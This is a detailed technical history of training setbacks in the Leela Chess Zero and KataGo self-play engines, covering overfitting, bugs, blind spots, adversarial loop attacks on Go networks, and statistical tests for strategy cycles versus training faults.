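The developers concluded that overfitting was "the largest factor" in the fall, ahead of the input faults and the search settings. They based this mainly on when the rating recovered. After they reconnected the inputs at about network 271, the rating rose briefly and then continued to fall. When they reduced the value weight at about network 287, it immediately began to recover. They also cited graphs of the training errors and their analysis of positions and of the network's two heads.

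On May 8, before the rating recovered, jkiliani wrote in *LCZero* that the team was resetting training to an earlier checkpoint, while keeping the newer games, to see whether the value head was overfitting. He also named FPU and the stored outputs as possible causes.

Another check compared the old program with lc0, the replacement crem had been writing. After the inputs were repaired, the two gave nearly the same results. The developers concluded that neither had a major bug, unless both had the same one.

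The lower PUCT setting stayed in place while the ratings recovered on the official chart, so it can't have caused the decline by itself. But jkiliani still ranked it high among the suspected causes on May 17, when outsiders were questioning whether the networks had recovered at all.

### Overlapping changes

The before-and-after comparison suggests that the value weight mattered, but other things were changing too, so its effect can't be isolated. Leela Chess Zero's developers also turned off the FPU reduction in training games. They mention this right after the cut in the value weight but don't give its date or its separate effect on the rating, so it may have contributed to the recovery.

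The repaired inputs could also have helped after a delay. Volunteers would have played roughly 430,000 games between networks 271 and 287. If the training window held 500,000 games, as Leela Zero's did, most of the faulty games would have left it by the time the rating began to rise. But that should have produced a gradual improvement, and the developers saw a sudden one.

All three interventions led to an immediate rise in the rating. Repairing the inputs helped for one network, lowering the learning rate helped for a few, and lowering the value weight had helped for four by May 14. When the developers announced on May 15 that they had a good theory, the latest recovery had lasted only slightly longer than the previous one. Four networks were weak evidence because the rating was already fluctuating.

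Even if the lower value weight caused the recovery, that wouldn't show that reuse caused the decline. Mistaken resignations could also have taught the value head wrong results, and lowering the value weight would have limited that damage too. To test the reuse theory, the developers could have trained two copies of network 237 on the same new games with the same settings, using each position 14 times for one copy and once for the other. The wiki page reports no such comparison.

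### Doubts about the recovery

On May 15, the forum user Kai Laskos reported in *LCZero* that network 292 was the strongest he had tested. Two days later, he wrote that the official rating had risen another 130 points but he could see no progress. Albert Silver played three networks against each other in fast games and compared his results with the official ratings:

| Network | Official rating relative to 223 | Albert Silver's result |
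|---|---|---|
| 223 | 0 | 0 |
| 253 | +241 | −8 |
| 303 | +311 | −57 |

Network 303 should have scored about 86% against network 223 according to the official ratings, but Albert Silver's result corresponds to about 42%. He had played hundreds of games, so the difference is unlikely to be chance. He also noticed that network 303 often ignored threats to its own king, even when the older network was already building a winning attack. Another tester rated the then-current network 60 points below those numbered in the 240s, but based on only 100 games.

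Part of the discrepancy may come from network size. If Laskos was right that network 227 was the first with 15 blocks, then network 223 was smaller, and the engine could search more positions with it in the same time. But from network 253 to network 303, the official rating rose by 70 points while Albert Silver's fell by 49. Size can't explain that fall, because both networks were large.

jkiliani suggested that the choice of openings might matter. Official matches started from the normal position, with some randomness in the moves, so they rewarded a network for learning better openings. Laskos and others started their games from a fixed set of openings, where that knowledge was less useful. Laskos replied that a strong program should be able to play well from any short, sound opening.

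He also suspected that each network's small gains over the previous one might not add up, which is how a rating can rise during a strategy cycle. Nobody published enough matches between networks 223 to 303 to show such a cycle. Albert Silver's tests showed a regression from network 253 to network 303, which casts doubt on the argument from network 287, because the developers had measured the recovery with the official rating.

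### The decision against a rollback

The developer Error323 proposed going back to the last strong network with a sound value head. The project would first put the counter on the same scale as the other inputs and reduce the reuse of positions. It would then fill the training window with games from version 0.10 and resume training. He also wanted to switch to lc0 as soon as possible, because it was much faster, and to copy DeepMind's settings where they were known.

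Some forum users demanded a return to version 0.7. jkiliani thought the team should instead find out which change had caused the damage and reverse only that one. A few volunteers tried to combine the value part of network 237 with network 302. Another user objected that this was human intervention in a project meant to learn entirely from self-play.

On May 19, crem announced that the developers would repair the existing training process rather than roll it back, starting with how they checked for overfitting. They had not properly separated training positions from test positions. If positions from the same game end up in both groups, a network that has memorised the game's result also does well on the test.

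They also planned to wait for 100,000 to 500,000 new games before training each network. At 135 positions a game, training would use each position almost four times on average with 100,000 games, and about 0.8 times with 500,000. To use each position once on average, the project needed about 380,000 games per network, which meant producing a new network every two and a half days instead of six a day.

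Meanwhile, the developers would rescale the counter, train a new 20-block network on the existing games, compare it with the old one, and choose between them. This was a compromise, since the new network wouldn't reuse the old one's weights but would still learn from games that the faulty networks had played.

On May 29, Albert Silver wrote, in a post quoted in *20x256 Leela seemed quite strong* (2018), that the developers were still looking for something that had gone wrong during the move to 15 blocks. Two days later, a user in *LCZero* expected lc0 to replace the old program within about a week. The run continued past network 370. When the developers began another run that August, they used larger batches to reduce overfitting, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Training run reset* (2018).

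## Leela Chess Zero's second run and restart

In summer 2018, while Leela Chess Zero's first run was still under way, the developers trained a new 20-block network from scratch in a run called test10. The network improved quickly, and improved sharply again when they cut the learning rate in July, but then seemed to stop improving and get weaker. This time the developers had properly separated test positions from training positions, so they could check whether the network was memorising games.

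### The first cut in the learning rate

Earlier test runs had divided the learning rate by three about every 20 networks. In a forum thread from July 2018, *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?*, the developer crem explained that test10 would instead copy what the team believed DeepMind had done, keeping the rate high until progress stopped and then dividing it by ten. The project had never finished a test run, so crem relied on published research for the claim that this produces a better final network.

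In the same thread, Banerjee warned that strength would fluctuate from one network to the next while the rate stayed high. The first cut came at network 10077. Another user posted these ratings, which appear to come from games with a search of 100 positions per move:

| Network | Elo |
|---|---|
| 10005 | 1,860 |
| 10035 | 2,562 |
| 10056 (best before the cut) | 2,646 |
| 10076 | 2,630 |
| 10077 (first after the cut) | 2,745 |
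| 10087 | 2,813 |
| 10091 | 2,809 |

Network 10077 gained 115 points over its predecessor, more than the previous 41 networks had gained together.

Within days, users suspected a decline. Kai Laskos found network 10093 about 50 rating points weaker than 10086, and 10104 about 20 points weaker, though both differences were within the margin of error. Network 10104 also solved 116 of 200 tactical problems, compared with 126 for 10086. Another user, however, reported that network 10101 had set several records on a different list.

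### The gap between training and test error

Dubslow argued in *Dubslow's analysis of Test 10 problems* (July 22) that the trouble had begun long before the cut. The evidence came from TensorBoard, a program that plots training statistics. One chart showed the value head's average squared error in predicting results, both on training positions and on positions held back for testing.

A network's training and test errors should stay close if it learns general principles, but its training error falls below its test error if it memorises games. In test10, the gap opened at about training step 120,000, around network 10010, and widened after the developers lowered the learning rate. Dubslow couldn't explain why a lower rate would make overfitting worse. The developers switched to larger batches at the same time, so the chart can't show which change widened the gap.

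The second sign Dubslow found was that the training error jumped each time the trainer added new games, then fell steeply. Suppose a network's error is 0.50 on games it has memorised and 0.70 on new ones. If a sixth of the games are new, the average error jumps to 0.53, then falls back as the network memorises those too. A network that predicted old and new games equally well would show no jump.

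Dubslow thought that the test error fell at the start of each cycle and rose later, as the training error dropped, but the test curve was noisy and Dubslow called this reading subjective. The pattern fits memorisation. If the new games had been harder to predict, the test error should have jumped along with the training error.

### Had rising strength hidden the problem?

Dubslow's main claim was that overfitting had harmed test10 almost from the start, but nobody had acted because the network kept getting stronger. In this account, the network was already too fragile to withstand the lower learning rate. Dubslow compared this change to the PUCT change in the first run. That run had also gained strength for a long time despite heavy reuse of its training positions.

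The gap was an early sign, since it appeared more than 60 networks before the cut. But test10 gained hundreds of Elo points while the gap persisted, so the developers couldn't use it to predict when, or whether, progress would stop. It is also unclear whether test10 would have improved faster without overfitting. Testing this would require a second run with less reuse of positions and otherwise the same settings.

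The evidence for the fall in strength is weaker than the evidence for the gap. Dubslow wrote that strength kept growing for 15 to 20 networks after the cut, then levelled off and fell, but gave no ratings. Network 10161, which the project produced a few days later, rated about 3,100 on a user-run list, well above the 2,866 that test10 had reached before the cut. The project sent this network to the Top Chess Engine Championship, where Leela Chess Zero won the fourth division with 14 wins, 12 draws and 2 losses, according to Chessdom's *Leela Chess Zero wins the gold medal in TCEC Div 4*. If test10 did regress in July, it still kept much of its earlier gain.

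### How often to use each position

Dubslow blamed the amount of reuse, even though test10 used each position only about once, compared with 14 times in the spring. With batches of 4,096 positions, 1,250 steps per network, 60,000 new games and an average of 84 positions per game, the same calculation as in the spring gives

$$\frac{4{,}096\times1{,}250}{60{,}000\times84}=1.016$$

The developers then raised the number of new games to 80,000, and Dubslow proposed going further.

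| Setting | Steps | New games | Uses per position | Uses of each game's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the move to larger batches | 1,250 | 60,000 | 1.016 | 85 |
| After the developers' reduction | 1,250 | 80,000 | 0.762 | 64 |
| Dubslow's proposal | 2,000 | 200,000 | 0.488 | 41 |

The last column shows why using each position even once might be too much, especially as neighbouring positions differ by only one move. Dubslow thought it would be ideal to use one position from each game, but this would make training much slower for little benefit.

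The developers had reduced reuse without noticeable effect when Dubslow wrote, which is evidence against reuse as the main cause. Dubslow had also heard that AlphaZero used each position about once, though DeepMind's earlier papers seemed to recommend less.

The proposal included a test in which the developers would first reduce reuse and watch the next five to ten networks, which would take about a day. If reuse was the cause, the jumps in training error should shrink. The developers would then temporarily lower the weight of the value loss to 0.25, as they had in the spring, to close the existing gap. This order would have helped separate the effects of the two changes.

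### Raising the learning rate again

Forum posts from the following days describe a different remedy. On July 28, the user Werewolf complained that the rating graph was "flat as a pancake", but three days later saw it "going up like a rocket". jkiliani explained that the developers had reset the learning rate to its initial value, and that the new networks were probably still considerably weaker than those from before the reset. The steep rise therefore began as a recovery from a drop that the reset had caused.

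A higher rate might have helped by overwriting what the network had memorised, but the posts don't report what happened to the gap or whether the developers tried Dubslow's figure of 0.49. The run's networks eventually got stronger. A user later estimated network 10480's rating at 3,397 Elo, with a margin of error of 52 points, after 100 games against five conventional engines.

Match results also depended on the time allowed. In late July, Laskos played test10's network 10190 against network 521 from the first run, which was smaller and faster. Network 10190 lost by about 83 Elo points with six seconds per game plus a tenth of a second per move, and by about 40 with ten times as long. Laskos expected the larger network to overtake the smaller one with even more time, although the margins of error were wide.

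In ovi... (2018), in *How to follow test20 experiment*, a volunteer set out test10's progress at each learning rate, using the best rating reached so far on the user-run list:

| Learning rate | Best rating at start | Best rating at end | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0 | 2,866 | 82.2% |
| 0.02 | 2,866 | 3,250 | 11.0% |
| 0.002 | 3,250 | 3,420 | 4.9% |
| 0.0002 | 3,420 | 3,488 | 1.9% |

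This summary can't show a regression, because it includes only networks that broke the previous record. Because of the July reset, which the summary leaves out, the networks in its second row didn't all train at a learning rate of 0.02.

### Starting again as test20

The developers changed their plans for test10 more than once. On July 11, crem expected to restart from scratch. A week later, crem thought they would promote test10 to the main run and continue. In August, crem announced the final learning rate cut, to 0.0002 at network 11013, in *Test10 learning rate has been lowered*, and said a new run would follow. On August 30, Leela Chess Zero announced that test10 had been a success but had reached its limit, and that the community had voted to restart as soon as possible.

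The new run, test20, fixed several bugs. It finally gave the network the count of moves since the last capture or pawn move. It also fixed a newly found bug that let the cache return outputs with the wrong history, and a minor error in counting repeated positions after a two-square pawn move.

The developers also planned other changes as experiments. They would produce about 40 networks a day, compared with about four at the start of test10, and use larger batches from the beginning. They would also adjust the resignation threshold during training so that about 95% of resignations would be correct.

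The largest change raised the PUCT constant from 1.2 to 5. The search then needed about one-seventeenth as many rollouts to give an untried move the same exploration bonus. The developers expected more varied openings and better tactics.

### A failed first start

Test20 went wrong before self-play began. Its first network was trained on random games, and the developers expected the value head's error to drop suddenly. It rose instead. They had planned to return to test10 if this happened, but the person who ran the training had a personal emergency, so volunteers' computers sat idle.

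After more than a day of further training and changes to the settings, the error fell and the developers went ahead. They used 57 intermediate networks, numbered 20000 to 20056, to reach the starting network, 20057. They didn't identify the fault in their announcement. In ovi...'s thread, another user wrote that the developers apparently hadn't set the network's initial random weights properly.

The rating chart also had sudden drops. Posts in the thread suggest two possible causes, the faulty starting weights and the changes to the resignation threshold. The self-play rating fell again when a developer made another change to the threshold in September, which supports the threshold explanation. The project started a parallel run, test30, partly to find out whether different starting weights would prevent the drops. By September 18, test30's training curves looked much smoother, which supports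 the idea that the starting weights were a cause. Both may have contributed.

### Slower progress and misleading ratings

After about 12 million games, test20 was rated about 2,490 on the user-run list, compared with about 3,100 for test10 after a similar number. But test10's learning rate had already been cut once by then, and test20's had not. When only the best ratings before the first cut are compared, test10's lead shrinks from about 600 points to 375.

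| | Test10 | Test20 |
|---|---|---|
| Best rating before the first cut | 2,866 | About 2,490 |
| Rating after about 12 million games | About 3,100 | About 2,490 |
| Games needed to reach a self-play rating of 4,120 | About 22 million | About 19 million |
| Outside rating at that point | 3,200–3,250 | About 3,000 |

Test20's learning rate dropped from 0.2 to 0.02 at network 20497. On the same list, the run's rating rose from 2,491 for network 20460 to 2,887 for network 20520.

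The last two rows show that the self-play rating was misleading. Against other programs, test20 was still at least 200 points weaker than test10, although by self-play rating it had overtaken test10, reaching 4,120 with fewer games.

ovi... attributed the slow start mainly to the higher PUCT setting, which was supposed to lead to a higher final strength. This volunteer described test20 as an experiment that changed one setting while test10 served as the control. In fact, the developers had changed at least half a dozen things, and the network had started badly, so a comparison of the two runs couldn't isolate the effect of PUCT.

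Another participant, Hans Ekbrand, said that test20 and test30 had no clear gap between training and test error. So a network can be weak without showing this warning sign. The size of the error is also an unreliable measure of strength. Another user pointed out that stronger networks produce games that are harder to predict, so the value head's error can rise while the program improves.

### Later runs

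LCZero's *What's going on with training!*, a progress report from June 2019, describes test40, the main training run since February. A network based on test40 and trained further using exact endgame databases had won season 15 of the Top Chess Engine Championship.

The developers were also testing ideas on smaller networks, and only test50 had beaten the baseline. It trained the value head to predict wins, draws and losses separately, and its search spent more effort on complicated positions than on obvious ones. Test53 removed the random moves from endgames and was clearly weaker than the run before it. In the test20 thread, some users had suggested reducing this randomness because the program might be learning to wait for its opponent's mistakes. The test53 result is evidence against removing it completely, but it comes from only one run with a small network.

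The report also suggests playing training games between different generations of the network to "prevent rock-paper-scissors sequences". The developers thought they were unlikely to adopt this, especially at the start of the next run, and they don't report seeing such a sequence.

### Training in 2025 and 2026

Leela Chess Zero now uses separate networks to generate training games and to play in tournaments. *On the Road to Perfection?* (2021) already described this division, with "T networks" trained by self-play and stronger "J networks" trained on the T networks' games. According to LCZero's *Networks and Runs*, a self-play run can take up to half a year. Contributors then train other networks on the stored games, which usually takes only one or two weeks and so lets them try more settings.

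Contributors can also skip some of the recorded games or use them in a different order. A bad period in a self-play run therefore needn't weaken the tournament network, as long as someone notices it and leaves out the games from that period.

The strongest listed network, BT4, is a Transformer that treats each of the board's 64 squares as a separate input. It learned from games generated by a run called test80. Jung (2026), in *Veröffentlichung über Lc0 neue BT4 Architektur*, reposted the developers' announcement that a machine-learning conference had accepted their paper on the design. In December 2025, users were already trying a successor, BT5, though one asked in *BT5-1024x15x32h-rpe-swa-2647500.pb.gz* (Peter and Ham) whether there was compelling evidence that it was stronger.

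The developers have also tried to improve BT4 through self-play. Every attempt, including those that reset and retrained parts of the network, only reached the previous strength, according to their latest update, which Jung reposted in April (*Lc0 Status Update*, 2026). The update includes no explanation for this. Training has stopped and started since January, when a storage server went offline during a data-centre move. The developers set up a replacement, but copying stopped at about 30%, and they didn't know whether they could recover the rest.

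## KataGo: positions that self-play stopped visiting

KataGo is an open-source Go program that David Wu began training in early 2019. By mid-2020 it was clearly stronger than Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, but it misjudged some positions that its own games rarely reached, including some from an opening sequence called the flying dagger. To correct this, Wu started some training games from such positions. He did the same after researchers exposed a more serious weakness in 2022.

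### Three runs from scratch

KataGo largely follows AlphaZero's method. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes several added techniques that let it overtake ELF OpenGo with about one-fiftieth of the computation. Wu also kept a gate like AlphaGo Zero's, but with a lower threshold of 100 wins in 200 games. A candidate 35 Elo points weaker would still pass about 9% of the time, so the gate blocked large falls in strength but not every small one.

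KataGo's training history lists three private runs. The first lasted seven days in February 2019. The second started from scratch that May and overtook the first in three and a half days. On the Jane Street blog, Wu credits "major bugfixes and minor optimizations" but doesn't name the bugs, and the training history also credits better settings. The third run, from December 2019 to June 2020, needed about two weeks to overtake the second. These restarts let Wu test improvements, and neither account attributes them to a fall in strength.

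KataGo normally used a full search on only a quarter of its moves and a quick one on the rest, which produced more games. In one short experiment, Wu used 600 rollouts on every move instead, and the network overfitted badly for lack of data. Doubling the training window helped, but he suspected it didn't completely solve the problem.

### How a good line disappears

The flying dagger, named after the Chinese professional Mi Yuting, is a joseki, a standard sequence of moves in a corner. It can run to more than 50 moves, and one mistake can badly damage a player's position. A forum post, *Flying dagger tesujis*, describes some of its lines as very difficult or "outright blind spots" for programs trained without help.

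Self-play can preserve such a blind spot. KataGo adds random noise to the policy head's probabilities at the start of each full search, so the search sometimes tries unlikely moves. But Wu noticed in informal tests that even when the noise led the search to try a good move, a poor first evaluation could stop it from exploring that move further.

For example, suppose values run from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The usual move has a value of 0. Another move is just as good, but the network values it at −0.3 and gives it a probability of 0.1%. In one game, the noise raises that probability to 5.1%, but KataGo's search formula still gives the move only about four of 600 rollouts. In most games, the noise raises the probabilities of other moves instead, and this one gets no rollouts. The policy head therefore learns to keep its probability low, the move hardly ever appears in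 a game, and the value head is never trained on the results that would correct the −0.3.

Wu's first countermeasure was to guarantee a minimum number of rollouts to any move the search had tried:

$$n_{\text{forced}}=\sqrt{2PN}$$

Here $P$ is the move's probability after noise and $N$ is the number of rollouts so far. In the example, the minimum is about eight. If those rollouts reveal a good move, the ordinary search takes over. Otherwise, the program removes the extra rollouts from the policy head's training target, so the network doesn't learn to try bad moves. In two-day test runs, dropping both the minimum and the removal step lowered KataGo's rating from 1,329 to 1,276.

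A search with eight rollouts can reach at most eight moves ahead, which may not be enough in a 50-move fight. A long sequence also needs several unlikely moves in a row. If a line depends on five moves that the network plays 5% of the time each, it will occur about once in 3.2 million games, and the whole second run produced 4.2 million games.

### The hardest problem in the book

Wu's *Jane Street* post, from late 2019, uses problem 120 of *Igo Hatsuyoron*, a Japanese collection from 1713, as its example and doesn't discuss the flying dagger. Many players consider problem 120 the hardest Go problem ever composed. As far as Wu knew, every earlier program had failed on it almost completely, including the June 2019 version of KataGo. The unusual shapes hid key moves, and the fights left no room for error. He suspected that the failures came partly from too little exploration, and compared them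 to the ones that had held back AlphaStar and OpenAI Five.

Wu took the strongest network from the second run and trained it for another week, starting about 70% of its games from positions in the problem. About a sixth of those games began at the original position, and the rest began partway through human solutions or lines that KataGo had preferred. Wu didn't tell the program which moves people thought were best. In each game, he set White's compensation points so that KataGo evaluated the position as roughly even, which made every point matter.

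KataGo learned to handle most of the surprising tactics that people had found. It also proposed new moves that changed the likely result from a Black win by three points to a White win by one or two. Wu called it the first program with a good understanding of the problem, though it still made large errors in a few lines.

During the week, KataGo kept rediscovering known human variations and changing its preference among them, probably because the network's judgement was still changing as it learned. These changes resemble discarded tactics coming back, but Wu observed them informally and didn't test whether the variations formed a strategy cycle.

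The other 30% of games began normally, to keep KataGo good at ordinary Go. Wu didn't report whether this worked. He called the training informal and left open whether KataGo could have learned as much from the original position alone.

### Repairing the flying dagger

In the last 40 days of the third run, Wu applied the idea more broadly. According to KataGo's *Experimental Neural Nets* release notes, 5% to 10% of the training data came from outside starting positions or "hint" positions, where the search had to look more closely at a good move that might be surprising. KataGo still played all the games itself. According to the notes, Wu's team had trained the new networks to understand the flying dagger much better, but the notes include no measurements.

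KataGo's training history does show what happened to general strength. All three networks below used the same fixed amount of search in rating games.

| Day of run | Training | 20-block network | 30-block network | 40-block network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 117 | Ordinary self-play only | 1,529 | 1,643 | 1,687 |
| 129 | Outside positions added | 1,561 | 1,651 | 1,698 |
| 136.5 | Outside positions added | 1,547 | 1,653 | 1,680 |
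| 145.5 | Outside positions added | 1,539 | 1,648 | 1,690 |
| 150 | Learning rate cut | 1,577 | 1,759 | 1,788 |
| 157 | Learning rate cut again | 1,645 | 1,908 | 1,919 |

The 40-block network gained 74 points in the three weeks before day 117, but only three in the next four weeks. The 20-block network lost 22 points between days 129 and 145.5. The release notes suggest that some new networks were slightly weaker against earlier versions because they had to "spend effort" on unfamiliar shapes. This is the closest thing in KataGo's records to a fall in strength with a stated cause.

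The explanation is plausible but unproven. The networks may have learned about as much as they could at that learning rate. They improved sharply after cuts to the rate, while some of the outside positions were still in use, and the history attributes those gains to the cuts. According to the history, the rating games used varied opponents to avoid rock-paper-scissors effects, but nearly all the opponents came from the same run. A better test of the repair would have started old and new networks from flying dagger positions.

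A network trained without these positions provides some evidence that they mattered. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial policies in Go*, built a Transformer-based Go program for a different experiment. It beat one professional but lost its first game against another, Ryan Li, after falling behind in the flying dagger. When Li agreed to avoid the sequence, the program won. The two games against Li suggest, but don't prove, that the blind spot can develop again in a different kind of network.

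The flying dagger appeared again in July 2026, when Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, beat KataGo 2–1 in a match with a two-stone handicap (The Korea Times, *Humans strike back*, 2026). Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* says KataGo opened the second game with a long joseki, which Shin followed for more than 50 moves without error. A report in the Chinese newspaper 羊城晚报, *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), identifies the joseki as the flying dagger and says Shin chose it to leave less of the board open. He had started with a lead of about 17 points and won by four and a half. Neither report says KataGo misplayed the sequence, so the loss isn't evidence that the blind spot remained.

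### Ladders as an input

KataGo handles ladders, Go's long forced chases, differently from ELF OpenGo. Its network's inputs mark which stones a player could capture in a ladder now, one turn ago and two turns ago, and which moves would catch the opponent in a ladder. The network therefore only has to learn when a working ladder is worth playing, and doesn't have to learn to tell from distant stones whether it works.

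Removing all the special Go inputs, along with two shortcuts for ending games, lowered KataGo's rating from 1,329 to 1,168 in a two-day run. Wu didn't test the ladder inputs separately, so the result doesn't show how much of the loss came from them.

The inputs also don't solve every ladder problem, because they describe only the current position. The search may still have to find several good moves before a ladder appears. In the forum thread *KataGo Ladder Blindness*, sunshower (December 2021) posted a position in which a then-recent KataGo network chose a losing move after more than 500,000 rollouts because it misjudged a later ladder. The final network from the third run had no trouble with the position.

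This regression on one position had persisted since about June. The developer replied that the network was misreading a deep tactic that broke the ladder, called this "not exactly a blind spot", and offered to consider the position for training. One position is not enough to tell whether the newer network had become worse at ladders in general.

### The public run

Since late 2020, volunteers have continued training from where the third run ended. As of 2024, the new networks were performing well against the best from that run. In June 2025, the KataGo project released a version of the volunteers' software that reduced the risk of networks producing invalid numbers, which could have biased the training data or crashed the program on large boards.

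The run kept using outside positions. According to KataGo's documentation, they seem to bring "mild benefits against some opponents" and make the program more useful for analysis.

### Groups that form a loop

In 2022, researchers trained an attacking program to find weaknesses in a fixed copy of KataGo. The attacker eventually won by exploiting KataGo's poor judgement of large groups of stones that form a closed ring around other stones. The attacker was so weak at ordinary Go that even an amateur could beat it. One of the researchers reported in a 2023 discussion, *There are probably no superhuman Go AIs*, that it won 97% of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo. Without further training, it also won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

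Wu said in the discussion that Leela Zero, ELF and another program, MiniGo, badly misjudged the same kind of position when he tested them by hand. He thought the cause was how these convolutional networks count liberties, the empty points next to a group. In a group shaped like a branching tree, the network can add up the liberties from stone to stone. In a loop, the count may go all the way around and include the same liberties twice. The network would then count 12 liberties for a ring that has six, and a group in danger would look safe.

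Wu found some support for this theory by editing the positions. The misjudgement disappeared when he broke the loop, even if the stones inside remained surrounded. He was more than 70% confident that the network's design and a lack of examples together explained most of the problem. He estimated that large vulnerable loops occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so a counting method that fails on them still works well in almost all games.

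Later evidence weakened the part of the theory about network design. Tseng and colleagues' program used a Transformer instead of a convolutional network, but a retrained attacker still beat it in 78% of games. They concluded that the convolutional design wasn't the root cause. The shortage of examples remains a possible explanation.

### Did the repair hold?

By the time of the 2023 discussion, the public run had spent about two months starting a few tenths of a percent of its games from positions with encircling groups. Wu reported a "dramatic shift" in how the networks judged many of these positions. The networks were still improving, although some types of position seemed harder to learn. This change supports his view that the networks had lacked examples, but he was describing their predictions, not their results against an attacker.

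Tseng and colleagues later found that training on hand-made positions could protect KataGo against the known attack, but newly trained attackers could still beat it. The training had taught the network to handle many examples of the weakness but had not removed it.

Another participant in the discussion described how repairs like this could cause a strategy cycle. Suppose a network learns to avoid dangerous loops in one corner, so the attacker moves to the next. If the network forgets the first defence while learning the second, the attacker can eventually return to the first corner and win again. This was a thought experiment, and nobody in the discussion reported seeing it in KataGo.

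Whether the repair weakened ordinary play is harder to judge, because Wu gave no match results from before and after. More than 99% of games still started without an encircling group, so the repair took little training away from normal positions. In April 2025, KataGo's *Extra Networks* listed an alternative network that was probably as strong as the official ones in normal games, or slightly stronger, but might miss later fixes for blind spots. Work on those fixes was expected to continue through 2025.

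## Telling a strategy cycle from a bug or a training fault

KataGo's 20-block network lost 22 rating points in the weeks after Wu added unusual positions to its training. A fall like that can come from a strategy cycle, a fault or bad luck. A rating alone doesn't show the cause, but results against many different opponents often do.

### What each cause predicts

A strategy cycle changes which opponents a program can beat. A bug or overfitting usually makes the program do worse against nearly all opponents, including outside opponents that stay fixed. Bad luck follows no pattern, and its effect shrinks as a match gets longer.

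| Cause | Results against older checkpoints | Results against fixed outside opponents | What should end it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy cycle | Wins against some, losses to others | Better against some, worse against others | Training against the versions that win |
| Bug or overfitting | Worse against nearly all | Worse against nearly all | Fixing the fault |
| Forgetting | Worse against those that reach the forgotten positions | Worse against those that reach them | Putting those positions back into training |
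| Noise | No pattern | No pattern | Playing more games |

A bug that affects only certain positions can look like a strategy cycle, because it may cause losses only against opponents who reach those positions. A cycling program can also seem to get weaker in general if all its test opponents play alike. *Governing Strategic Dynamics* (2025) describes a similar problem in evolving populations, where a strong strategy can look weak at an unfavourable phase of the cycle.

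A plateau in performance is weaker evidence of a cycle than a drop. *DiffFP* (2025) notes that self-play can stall even in a game without cycles, either because no small change to the policy improves it or because the network cannot represent better play.

### Separating strength from cycles

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* gives a method for splitting a table of results into a part that strength explains and a cyclic part. It starts by converting each win rate $p_{ij}$ of player $i$ against player $j$ into log-odds:

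$$a_{ij}=\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}$$

A win rate of 50% becomes 0, 70% becomes +0.85 and 30% becomes −0.85. Each player's strength $r_i$ is the average of its row, including a zero for playing itself. Subtracting the difference in strength from each result leaves the cyclic part $c_{ij}$:

$$r_i=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}a_{ij},\qquad c_{ij}=a_{ij}-(r_i-r_j)$$

In the first example, A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 70% of the time.

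| Log-odds | A | B | C | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.85 | −0.85 | 0 |
| B | −0.85 | 0 | +0.85 | 0 |
| C | +0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | 0 |

All three strengths are zero, so there is nothing to subtract and the whole table is cyclic.

In the second example, checkpoint 30 scores 30% against each of the others, which are equally strong.

| Log-odds | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
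| 10 | 0 | 0 | +0.85 | 0 | +0.21 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | +0.85 | 0 | +0.21 |
| 30 | −0.85 | −0.85 | 0 | −0.85 | −0.64 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | +0.85 | 0 | +0.21 |

The 0.85 difference between +0.21 and −0.64 fully explains checkpoint 30's results, so the cyclic part is zero. A temporary training fault would produce this pattern.

*Re-evaluating Evaluation* also examines a real loop among Go programs. A version of AlphaGo that used its value network won 70% of its games against one that used its policy network. The policy version won every game against another program, Zen, but Zen beat the value version 60% of the time. Elo ratings fitted to these three programs and five other versions of AlphaGo predicted the wrong winner in two of the three match-ups. Giving each player two extra numbers to describe the cyclic part of the results corrected both predictions. The loop was among different programs, not successive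 checkpoints from one training run.

### When the cyclic part is misleading

A game can have a cyclic part without having a loop. *On the Limitations of Elo* describes a type of game in which three players have a clear order, but one rating per player can't fit the results. Suppose player 1 wins 55% of games against each of the other two, and player 2 wins 95% against player 3. The method gives a cyclic part of 0.98, larger than in the pure loop above. It also rates player 2 above player 1, because player 2's high win rate against player 3 raises its average.

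A developer therefore has to check that each player in a suspected loop beats the next. Singh and Davidov (2026) explain in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data* that a loop appears only when the cyclic part outweighs the differences in strength. In this example, the gap in strength between players 1 and 3 is 1.18, so a cyclic part of 0.98 isn't enough to reverse the result.

*Elo Ratings in the Presence of Intransitivity* proposes a single number for the balance between the two parts:

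$$I=\frac{1+\text{size of the cyclic part}}{1+\text{size of the strength part}}$$

The size of each part is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. A value above 1 means the cyclic part is larger. The pure loop scores about 3.1, the weak checkpoint 0.33, and the three players in a clear order 0.77.

None of this works if the right matches are missing. When each version plays only its predecessor, some set of strengths always fits every result exactly, so the cyclic part is zero even if the versions are going in circles. Singh and Davidov prove that their test can't detect a cycle in such a chain. The ratings also depend on which matches the developer chose. In the pure loop, A rates about 294 Elo points above C if only A–B and B–C are played, but 147 points below C if only B–C and C–A are played. Playing all three pairs shows that no single set of ratings fits the results.

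### How much is noise

In a match of $n$ games without draws between equal players, two standard errors of the score are $2\sqrt{0.25/n}=1/\sqrt{n}$. For 200 games, that is about 7 percentage points, or roughly 50 Elo. *ShuttleArena* (Ding, 2026) gives the same margin for 200-rally matches between checkpoints of a simulated badminton player. When Leela Chess Zero's test10 seemed to lose 50 Elo in July 2018, Kai Laskos noted in *Something goes wrong with lc0 since yesterday?* that he had played 200 games, so a fall of that size was within two standard errors.

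Small differences take far more games to detect:

| Real difference | Expected score | Games before it equals two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 100 Elo | 64% | About 50 |
| 50 Elo | 57% | About 200 |
| 20 Elo | 53% | About 1,200 |
| 10 Elo | 51% | About 4,800 |

Even a 400-game match leaves a wide margin of error in Elo. Wu reported that KataGo beat ELF OpenGo in 246 of 400 games with one set of time and search settings and in 254 with another. These results put KataGo ahead by 81 ± 36 and 96 ± 37 Elo. KataGo was clearly stronger in both matches, but the 15-point difference between them could easily be chance.

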